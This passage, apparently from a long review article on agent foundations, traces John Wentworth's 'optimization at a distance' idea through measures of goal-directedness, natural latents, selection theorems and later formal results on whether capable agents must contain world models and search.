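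Suppose an agent wants the first of four equally likely outcomes, and its action gives that outcome a probability of 0.7 and the second outcome 0.3. The divergence is 1.12 bits. Spreading the remaining 0.3 evenly over all three unwanted outcomes would have been just as good and needs only 0.64 bits, so Garrabrant's measure gives 0.64 and counts the rest as wasted motion. This measure takes account of the goal, which Wentworth's count leaves out. It can never exceed the divergence, so the limit his theorem places on the divergence applies to it too. But it still needs a default. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, later adapted a method for inferring goals from behaviour to measure how far a system pursues a known utility function or one from a given class.

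### Local decisions and resources

Wentworth also wanted to use coherence theorems, which show that an agent that avoids certain kinds of waste must act as if it has a utility function. Suppose someone pays a dollar to swap a pepperoni pizza for mushroom, another to swap mushroom for anchovy, and a third to swap anchovy for pepperoni. They end up with the original pizza and three dollars less. If they prefer more money to less, no utility function over toppings describes their choices. Without that assumption the argument fails, because we can always invent a utility function that favours whatever they did.

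Money works here because more of it is better and because amounts add up across decisions. The general difficulty, which Wentworth called the "measuring stick of utility" problem, is how a program could find the resources in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics, without any prior idea of what the agents are. One reader noted that a resource in an enemy's hands makes an agent worse off, so we may have to define the agent first, perhaps as an optimizer at a distance. Wentworth agreed and said that his next post would derive a solution from that idea.

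That post was *Distributed Decisions*. In the phased-array picture, many small actions added up to a distant effect, and Wentworth now considered how far apart those actions can be. A group of friends wants to watch a film, and two of them separately check whether it is on Netflix. A single person who checked twice would be forgetful, but the friends may be acting sensibly if talking to each other is slower than checking. Each decision maximizes expected utility given the information available where someone makes it. This works because the action cannot affect possible worlds that that information has ruled out, so the decision-maker can ignore them.

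Companies work like this on a larger scale. A cashier in upstate New York doesn't need to know the details of station 13 on an assembly line in Shenzhen. But if that station spends an extra 10 cents on each item, the cashier has to charge about 10 cents more, and if the line stops for a day and produces 10,000 fewer items, the shops have to sell 10,000 fewer. A few numbers therefore connect many local decisions, and Wentworth proposed that these numbers are, roughly, the resources. Likewise, if only a small summary of the actions reaches a distant target, the parts of that summary are the resources.

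He noticed that this includes too much. The concrete in a shop's walls carries information about the concrete in a factory's walls, but nobody at the shop can spend that concrete. Lang worried instead that resources get used up, whereas the summaries in the Telephone Theorem persist indefinitely. He partly answered this himself by noting that money a buyer spends is still available to the seller. Wentworth replied that he shared most of these confusions. He wrote that resources have to be more than well-conserved summaries, and that the missing condition involves control or "ownership" and additivity. He thought that actions probably need further conditions too.

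This is a large concession. A payment leaves the total amount of money unchanged, so a summary of what is conserved does not show who can spend it, and a coherence theorem can't be applied without that information. The measuring stick was supposed to help us find agents in a world described only by its physics, but because ownership requires an owner, it now seems that we can't recognize the measuring stick until we have found the agents.

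### What an observation is worth

The loss theorem compares two distributions over an agent's outputs and doesn't include what the agent has observed. In 2023 Wentworth conjectured that one bit of observation can unlock at most one bit of optimization. For this conjecture he measured optimization differently. The system receives a random goal and acts on it, and the amount of optimization is the number of bits an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome.

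The conjecture holds in his first example. The outcome is 0 if the agent's action matches a hidden coin flip and 1 if it doesn't. An agent that can't see the coin has no influence, since the outcome is 50/50 whatever it does. An agent that sees the coin can choose the outcome, so one bit of observation yields one bit of optimization.

Wentworth soon found a counterexample, building on suggestions from a reader, Yair Halberstadt. In it, a 50-bit password guards a channel that can carry a million bits. An agent without the password can only guess, and on average it gets about a billionth of a bit through. Once the agent observes the password, it can send all million bits, so 50 bits of observation allow about a million bits of optimization.

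The one-for-one exchange does hold for a related quantity, as Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd had shown in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). They compared controllers that act blindly with controllers that first observe the system, and measured how much entropy each can remove from it. Their theorem is:

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A)

Here ΔH is the entropy that a controller removes in one step, ΔH_blind is the most that any blind controller could remove, and I(X; A) is the information that the controller's action A carries about the system's initial state X. In their simplest example, the system is a random bit, and the controller can leave it alone or flip it. A blind controller removes no entropy, but a controller that sees the bit can always make it 0, which removes one bit of entropy using one bit of information.

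*Proof Explained*, a later exposition of the theorem, explains the main idea. When an observing controller takes a particular action, it behaves just like a blind controller that always takes that action, except that it faces a narrower range of starting states. It therefore removes at most ΔH_blind of entropy in those cases. Averaging over the actions gives H(X | A) − H(Y | A) ≤ ΔH_blind, where Y is the final state. The initial entropy H(X) exceeds H(X | A) by I(X; A), and the final entropy H(Y) is at least H(Y | A), so the theorem follows.

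Because of those narrower ranges, ΔH_blind has to be the maximum over *all* starting distributions, not just the actual one, which makes the theorem much weaker than it looks. Suppose the 50-bit password protects a disk holding a million random bits, and anyone who enters it can wipe the disk. A blind controller facing a random password removes almost no entropy, while a controller that knows the password removes a million bits. The theorem permits this because one possible starting distribution has a fixed password, and a blind controller that always types that password would wipe the disk every time, so ΔH_blind is a million bits. The theorem limits how much information can add to the best blind result under the most favourable starting distribution, but in a given situation a few bits of observation can still increase the entropy removed by far more than a few bits.

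The corresponding theorem for expected utility, which is closer to what Wentworth means by optimization, is empty because its information term adds nothing to the bound. The average gain over many situations cannot exceed the gain in the best one, so a blind controller that starts in the best situation and takes the best action there does at least as well as any observing controller.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, avoided the restriction to entropy and to a single step. They considered a world with *n* states and *m* actions, in which an agent collects reward over time and every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. Learning which action is best in each state then provides exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the world, or 20 bits with ten states and four actions.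 This is because there are *mⁿ* possible policies, and each is best in an equal share of the possible worlds. The shares are equal because swapping the effects of actions turns a world where one policy is best into a world where another is.

This result covers rewards over any length of time, so it suits distant goals better. However, the information comes from knowing that the policy is optimal, not from anything inside the agent. A policy of taking the same action in every state is optimal in as many worlds as any other policy, and when it is optimal it provides the same 20 bits. An object that does no planning, such as a rock, would therefore score as well as a planner in a world where its fixed behavior happened to be optimal.

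### The search for a small summary

Unlike these theorems, Wentworth's redefinition of actions and his account of resources require the amount of information that reaches a distant target to be small. As Chan, Lang and Jenner had pointed out in their 2023 review, the Telephone Theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Nate Soares's review of the same year distinguished two things that Wentworth had treated as one. The first is the information that distant parts of a system share, such as the temperature of a gas. The second is a short summary of local details that captures everything they reveal about the shared information, such as the average energy of a sample of molecules. Wentworth had thought that if the shared information is small, a short summary must exist. Soares replied that this doesn't follow, and that the statistical theorem Wentworth relied on, a generalization of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois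 theorem, assumes such a summary. Wentworth agreed that this was a "great big gap". The gap also affects resources, because unless a short summary exists, the theorem can't be used to show that summaries are sums over local parts.

In 2023 Wentworth proposed a new foundation, the Lightcone Theorem, which doesn't need infinitely many layers. It starts with a system in which each variable interacts directly only with its neighbours, and calls the system's initial state X⁰. The variables are then redrawn at random in rounds, each according to the current values of its neighbours. Influence spreads by at most one step per round, so after *T* rounds, two regions at least 2*T* steps apart share no source of randomness except X⁰ and are independent given X⁰. X⁰ therefore accounts for everything distant regions share, but it isn't small, since in a chain of 1,000 variables it consists of 1,000 values.

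Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have since worked mainly with natural latents. A latent is a variable used in a model to explain what we observe. It is natural, for two parts of the world, if the parts are independent once we know it and if we can learn as much about it from either part alone as from both together. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent for two distant samples of the gas. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell proved that when two observers make the same predictions but explain them with different latents, these conditions guarantee that one observer's latents can be worked out from the other's. The guarantee still holds when the conditions are slightly violated, so this work applies to finite systems and answers one of Soares's complaints.

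The definition of a natural latent does not guarantee the small summary that the 2022 post assumed. If two computers hold perfect copies of a million-bit file, the file itself is a natural latent of a million bits. A natural latent also does not always exist. When someone presses one of the four noisy buttons at random, any press can lead to any value at the next layer. Only a variable unrelated to both the press and the value then meets the second condition, and such a variable cannot explain why they are correlated. Any proof that agents and their distant targets interact through a small summary will therefore need an assumption about the world beyond the two conditions that define a natural latent.

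## The theorem the post was meant to support, 2021 to 2026

Wentworth's work on summaries concerns what passes between an agent and its target. He wrote "Optimization at a Distance" as groundwork for a theorem about what must be inside the agent.

### Selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth asked what the "type signature" of an agent is. In programming, a type signature describes what kind of thing a function takes in and gives out. For an agent, he wanted to know what its parts are, what data structures could represent them, how they exchange information with each other and with the environment, and how this abstract description maps onto the physical system. His open questions included what an agent's actions and observations are, and whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal architecture. He took up the first in the May 2022 post.

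A selection theorem identifies the type signatures that a selection process, such as evolution, machine learning or competition between firms, tends to produce in a broad class of environments. For example, animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and Wentworth suggested looking for a general theorem about agents that would explain this.

Coherence arguments supply part of what the theorem needs. The pizza argument shows that inconsistent choices are costly, but not that people who make them are rare. To show that, we need a process that removes such people, such as a market in which traders who waste money go bankrupt. Coherence theorems also derive only a small part of a type signature. They take the available bets as given, and they show only that an agent behaves *as if* it had a utility function and probabilities, which need not correspond to anything inside it. The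 conclusion is weaker still if the agent has internal state, because the agent may then balance several utility functions, so that it cannot do better by one without doing worse by another.

DragonGod, who reviewed the post on LessWrong, found selection theorems the most promising approach of their kind but doubted that "agent" is the right category. Language models trained only to predict text are powerful but do not fit the usual picture of an agent. We can describe a calculator as an agent in an environment, but this does not help us predict what it will display. DragonGod wanted theorems about whatever optimization processes produce, agents or not. The theorem Wentworth later pursued partly meets this objection, because its premise refers only to "a system".

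### The target

The alignment researcher Thomas Kwa wrote down the theorem Wentworth was working toward in his sequence *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*. It says that if a system steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, then it very likely contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system's size, optimization power or some similar quantity grows. Kwa offered $5,000 to anyone who stated this precisely and proved it before Wentworth did. A disproof could also win if it came with a proof of a well-motivated weaker statement. The prize was due to shrink to zero over about a year. In April 2024, after that year had passed, the researcher Alex Altair wrote that there was still not even a conjecture, because nobody had defined the terms well enough.

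The May 2022 post supplies the theorem's premise by explaining "far away" in terms of layers. It contributes nothing to the conclusion, because it treats an agent as a region of the causal graph and does not examine that region's internal structure. Wentworth took up internal structure in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), which sets out what would count as a solution.

A search process, in his sense, is a subsystem that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it well. It interacts with the rest of the system only through the goal and the plan, which together form a layer around it, like the shell of air around the toaster. The world model is a subsystem that takes in observations and answers queries from the search process, though Wentworth called the form of those queries a wide-open question. Some leakage through the layer is allowed.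 For example, a cosmic ray that flips a bit in someone's brain physically crosses the layer but carries no useful information.

These definitions exclude most existing results. Wentworth wrote that "behavior equivalence gets no credit", which rules out coherence theorems. He also rejected any framework in which the environment has no hidden state. The standard is higher for a disproof, which must rule out every realistic framework, than for a proof, which can use any one of them. This asymmetry is reasonable while the claim is still vague, but it makes the claim hard to refute, since its defenders can answer a counterexample by adding a condition.

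A reader, Thane Ruthenis, explained why the theorem might be true. To control a distant point, a system must offset everything else that acts on that point, which requires prediction. It must also find responses to disturbances it has never met. Ruthenis gave the example of a thermostat that keeps a room warm while a hostile civilization tries to cool it. An ordinary thermostat needs no such abilities, so Ruthenis proposed adding the condition that the system must steer *robustly*. Wentworth replied that he had always intended this condition and had not noticed that Kwa's version lacked it.

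### Systems that steer without planning

One reader offered a black hole as a counterexample, since it steers distant matter but is mostly vacuum. One answer is that physicists assign black holes an enormous entropy, so although the matter ends up in a small region of space, it could be in any of a vast number of microscopic states. Alex Flint, whose definition of an optimizing system already required robustness, suggested a nuclear bomb as another counterexample but saw that the same answer applies. Another reader added that a bomb does the same thing whatever its surroundings, so the theorem might require actions that fit the starting situation.

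Flint also suggested a virus that makes a whole population cough, and a computer that waits a day and then uses a security flaw to take over machines across the internet. Neither is robust, because people develop immunity and vaccines, and someone patches the flaw. Another reply was that computers almost never contain such a program unless a person put it there, so the system should include the programmer, who does have a world model. Flint answered that a human is a much less likely arrangement of atoms than the program is. This is a good point, because "very likely" means nothing until someone specifies a distribution over systems.

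Natural selection is the hardest of these cases. A species that spreads into new regions and transforms them steers distant places fairly robustly. Its DNA is something like a model of its environment, and selection is something like a very short-sighted search, but neither is a separate subsystem. Flint imagined a computer that sends out simple robots each day and makes more of whichever kind collected the most of some resource. The computer has no obvious world model. Its engineers could speed up the process by training a predictor on video from the robots and then searching for robot policies with good predicted results. The system would then have an easily identifiable model and search, added to make an existing process faster. If that is typical, pressure for speed produces the separate model and search, and speed is not part of the theorem's premise.

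Flint's other argument was a recipe for mixing modelling and planning. Suppose an agent must decide how long before a flight to leave home, and the penalty for a bad choice grows with the square of the error. The best answer is 60 minutes in one model of the traffic and 100 in another, and the evidence favours the first by three to one. An agent that models and plans separately works out these odds, then computes the best plan, 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 100 = 70 minutes. Flint's agent starts with any plan, say 90 minutes. It repeatedly samples some models, scores each against the evidence, and nudges the plan toward each model's best answer in proportion to the score. The nudges balance at 70 minutes.

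With a vast number of possible models, the agent would still reach a good plan without ever storing its overall view of the world in memory. But it would need more computation than the agent with separate parts. Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version must separate modelling from planning.

### Why selection might favour search

Because of Flint's recipe, the theorem cannot hold for every system that steers well. At best, it holds for most of the systems that selection produces. Wentworth had already explained why he expected this in the last post of the sequence, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022).

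Wentworth meant a search that works through constraints, rather than one that lists complete plans and scores each one. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might start with the tightest constraint, such as a free hour in the calendar, and then choose a shop near wherever they will be. Ignoring most of the constraints at first is a general way to produce rules of thumb. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the rule of preferring directions that reduce the straight-line distance to the exit. Such rules depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a busy person can also use the free-hour rule to plan a workout or a film. Wentworth connected this to distance by arguing that if far-apart parts of the world interact only through small summaries, controlling those summaries is useful for many different goals. This step again assumes that the summaries are small.

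His argument that training will produce search rests on compactness. Suppose a network has 100 parameters with ten possible values each. A behaviour that fixes 50 of them occurs in 10⁵⁰ settings, while one that fixes 90 occurs in 10¹⁰, so training is far more likely to find the first. A system that faces varied problems will therefore tend to use a few general methods instead of many specialised ones. A general search process can also solve its own subproblems. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may involve finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and a process that accepts any pair of cities can do both.

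Ivan Vendrov had argued that training does not select for search. The points about rules of thumb substantially changed his mind, but he rejected the argument from compactness because he thought training favours parameters with small values, which is different from favouring a short description. He added that if most parameters were free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, yet performance fell dramatically beyond a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that having half the directions free is already a lot. That seems right, since 50 free parameters were enough for an overwhelming advantage in the example above. Ruthenis offered an argument that does not depend on compactness, namely that agents often meet situations for which they could not have memorized a response, and that only general problem-solvers survive when failure in them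 is fatal.

These are good reasons to expect general methods, but weaker reasons to expect a separate world model and search process, because Flint's blended agent is also general and has a short program.

### Later attempts

Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) came out of a project in which he led a team of six. In its setup, an environment sends an observation to a policy, which updates its memory and sends back an action. The plan is to run every policy in a wide class of environments, keep the policies that perform well, and ask how agent-like they are. The class must be diverse, because if it contained only mazes without loops, a policy that keeps to the left wall would always succeed.

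Another unwanted survivor is a giant look-up table, which lists an action for every possible history. With ten possible observations per step, it needs 10²⁰ rows for the twentieth step alone, so Altair proposed removing it with a limit on description length. He hoped to find a function that takes a policy's length, running time and performance and gives the minimum agent structure the policy must have, but he did not define "agent structure". A limit on length would not remove Flint's blended agent, which uses extra computation rather than extra length. Altair took actions and observations as given, and noted that his setting leaves out the problems of embedded agency. He suggested that distance could be included through performance measures that concern increasingly distant parts of the environment.

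Wentworth and David Lorell proved a result about distance in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). At each step, an agent sees the state of the world and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the next state. Only the final state has value. Suppose a robot can move between any of three rooms in one step, but always stays where it is. When it is in room A, staying is optimal only if A is at least as good a final state as B and C. The same goes for the other two rooms, so the robot's policy is optimal only if all three are equally good. A robot that always goes to A is optimal whenever A is best. The result depends on valuing only the final state, because a large enough reward for staying put at each step would make the first robot's policy optimal even if the rooms differed in value.

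This proves, in a very simple world, what Wentworth had promised in May 2022, that some systems optimize at a distance and others do not. The proof needs no money or other resource, only a gap in time between the decisions and what has value. The theorem does not exclude the rock by itself. Like the first robot, the rock stays wherever someone puts it, but the robot fails the test because it could have moved. A rock has no alternatives, so it is optimal for any values. We can exclude it only after deciding what its possible actions are, and the theorem takes those as given. The proof also fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state. The result concerns only behaviour, so it would earn no credit under Wentworth's 2022 rules.

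Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, came closer to the first half of the conclusion. Their agent receives a goal, sees the full state of a finite environment and chooses actions. For every goal made of up to *n* successive sub-goals, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. They proved that anyone who can query such an agent can work out the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

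√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method estimates a probability by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose that pushing a door opens it 70% of the time. We ask the agent to make the door open either more than *k* times in 100 pushes or at most *k* times, and we vary *k*. A good agent switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" at about *k* = 70, which reveals the probability. For a probability of 0.5 and goals of depth 201, the error in the estimate is at most 0.05 if the agent is optimal, and 0.07 if it succeeds only half as often as the best agent.

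The same paper supports Wentworth's emphasis on distance. Richens and colleagues showed that one can recover nothing about these probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at goals for immediate outcomes, because a single policy can be optimal for those goals whatever the probabilities are. World models become necessary only when goals take several steps to achieve.

However, the world model is in the policy, and the theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses it to plan. Since the result holds for any architecture, a giant look-up table that gave good actions for every goal would also contain a world model in this sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous, since even a policy for choosing actions can count as an implicit model. The theorem's agent also takes in a goal and returns suitable actions, so the agent as a whole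 comes close to fitting Wentworth's definition of a search process. The theorem therefore assumes something like search and derives the model from it.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) presented his results as selection theorems in Wentworth's sense and removed several restrictions. His agents may act at random, need to do well only on average, and may see only part of the environment's state. Agents that see only part of the state need memory. Suppose an agent reaches the same junction after two different journeys and must bet on whether the left path leads to food. The probability that it does is 0.9 after one journey and 0.1 after the other. If the agent's memory does not distinguish the journeys, it must bet the same way in both cases, and its chance of success falls short of the best possible by 44% on average. If the shortfall is smaller, the agent's memory must distinguish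 the journeys.

One such bet shows only whether the agent treats the event as more likely than not. To find the probability itself, Nayebi let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the bet to a 65% lottery but not to a 75% one, it puts the event's probability at around 70%.

This answers Wentworth's complaint about frameworks without hidden state, but it moves away from his premise. In these tests someone else prescribes the actions and the agent only bets on the results, so it shows skill at prediction without steering anything. Nayebi argued that this setup loses no generality, since any agent can privately commit to one of two plans before acting. He also derived "informational modularity", which requires only that memory keep the distinctions each group of tests needs. It does not imply that the agent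 has separate parts. None of his theorems concerns search, and his framework again takes actions and observations as given.

All four attempts thus start from the interface that Wentworth had hoped to derive. Two other proposals from 2022 try to locate agents in a causal graph without using distance. Andrew Critch looks for a boundary layer that separates a system's inside from its environment, with one part carrying influence inwards and another carrying it outwards. This keeps the boundary at the system's surface, whereas Wentworth wanted to define actions and observations by what survives far from the system. *Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. This definition handles the rock better than distance does, because a rock that props open a door would lie there just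 the same if its weight made the door swing shut. But a modeller has to choose the variables before applying the test, and that choice is much of what makes the boundary problem hard.
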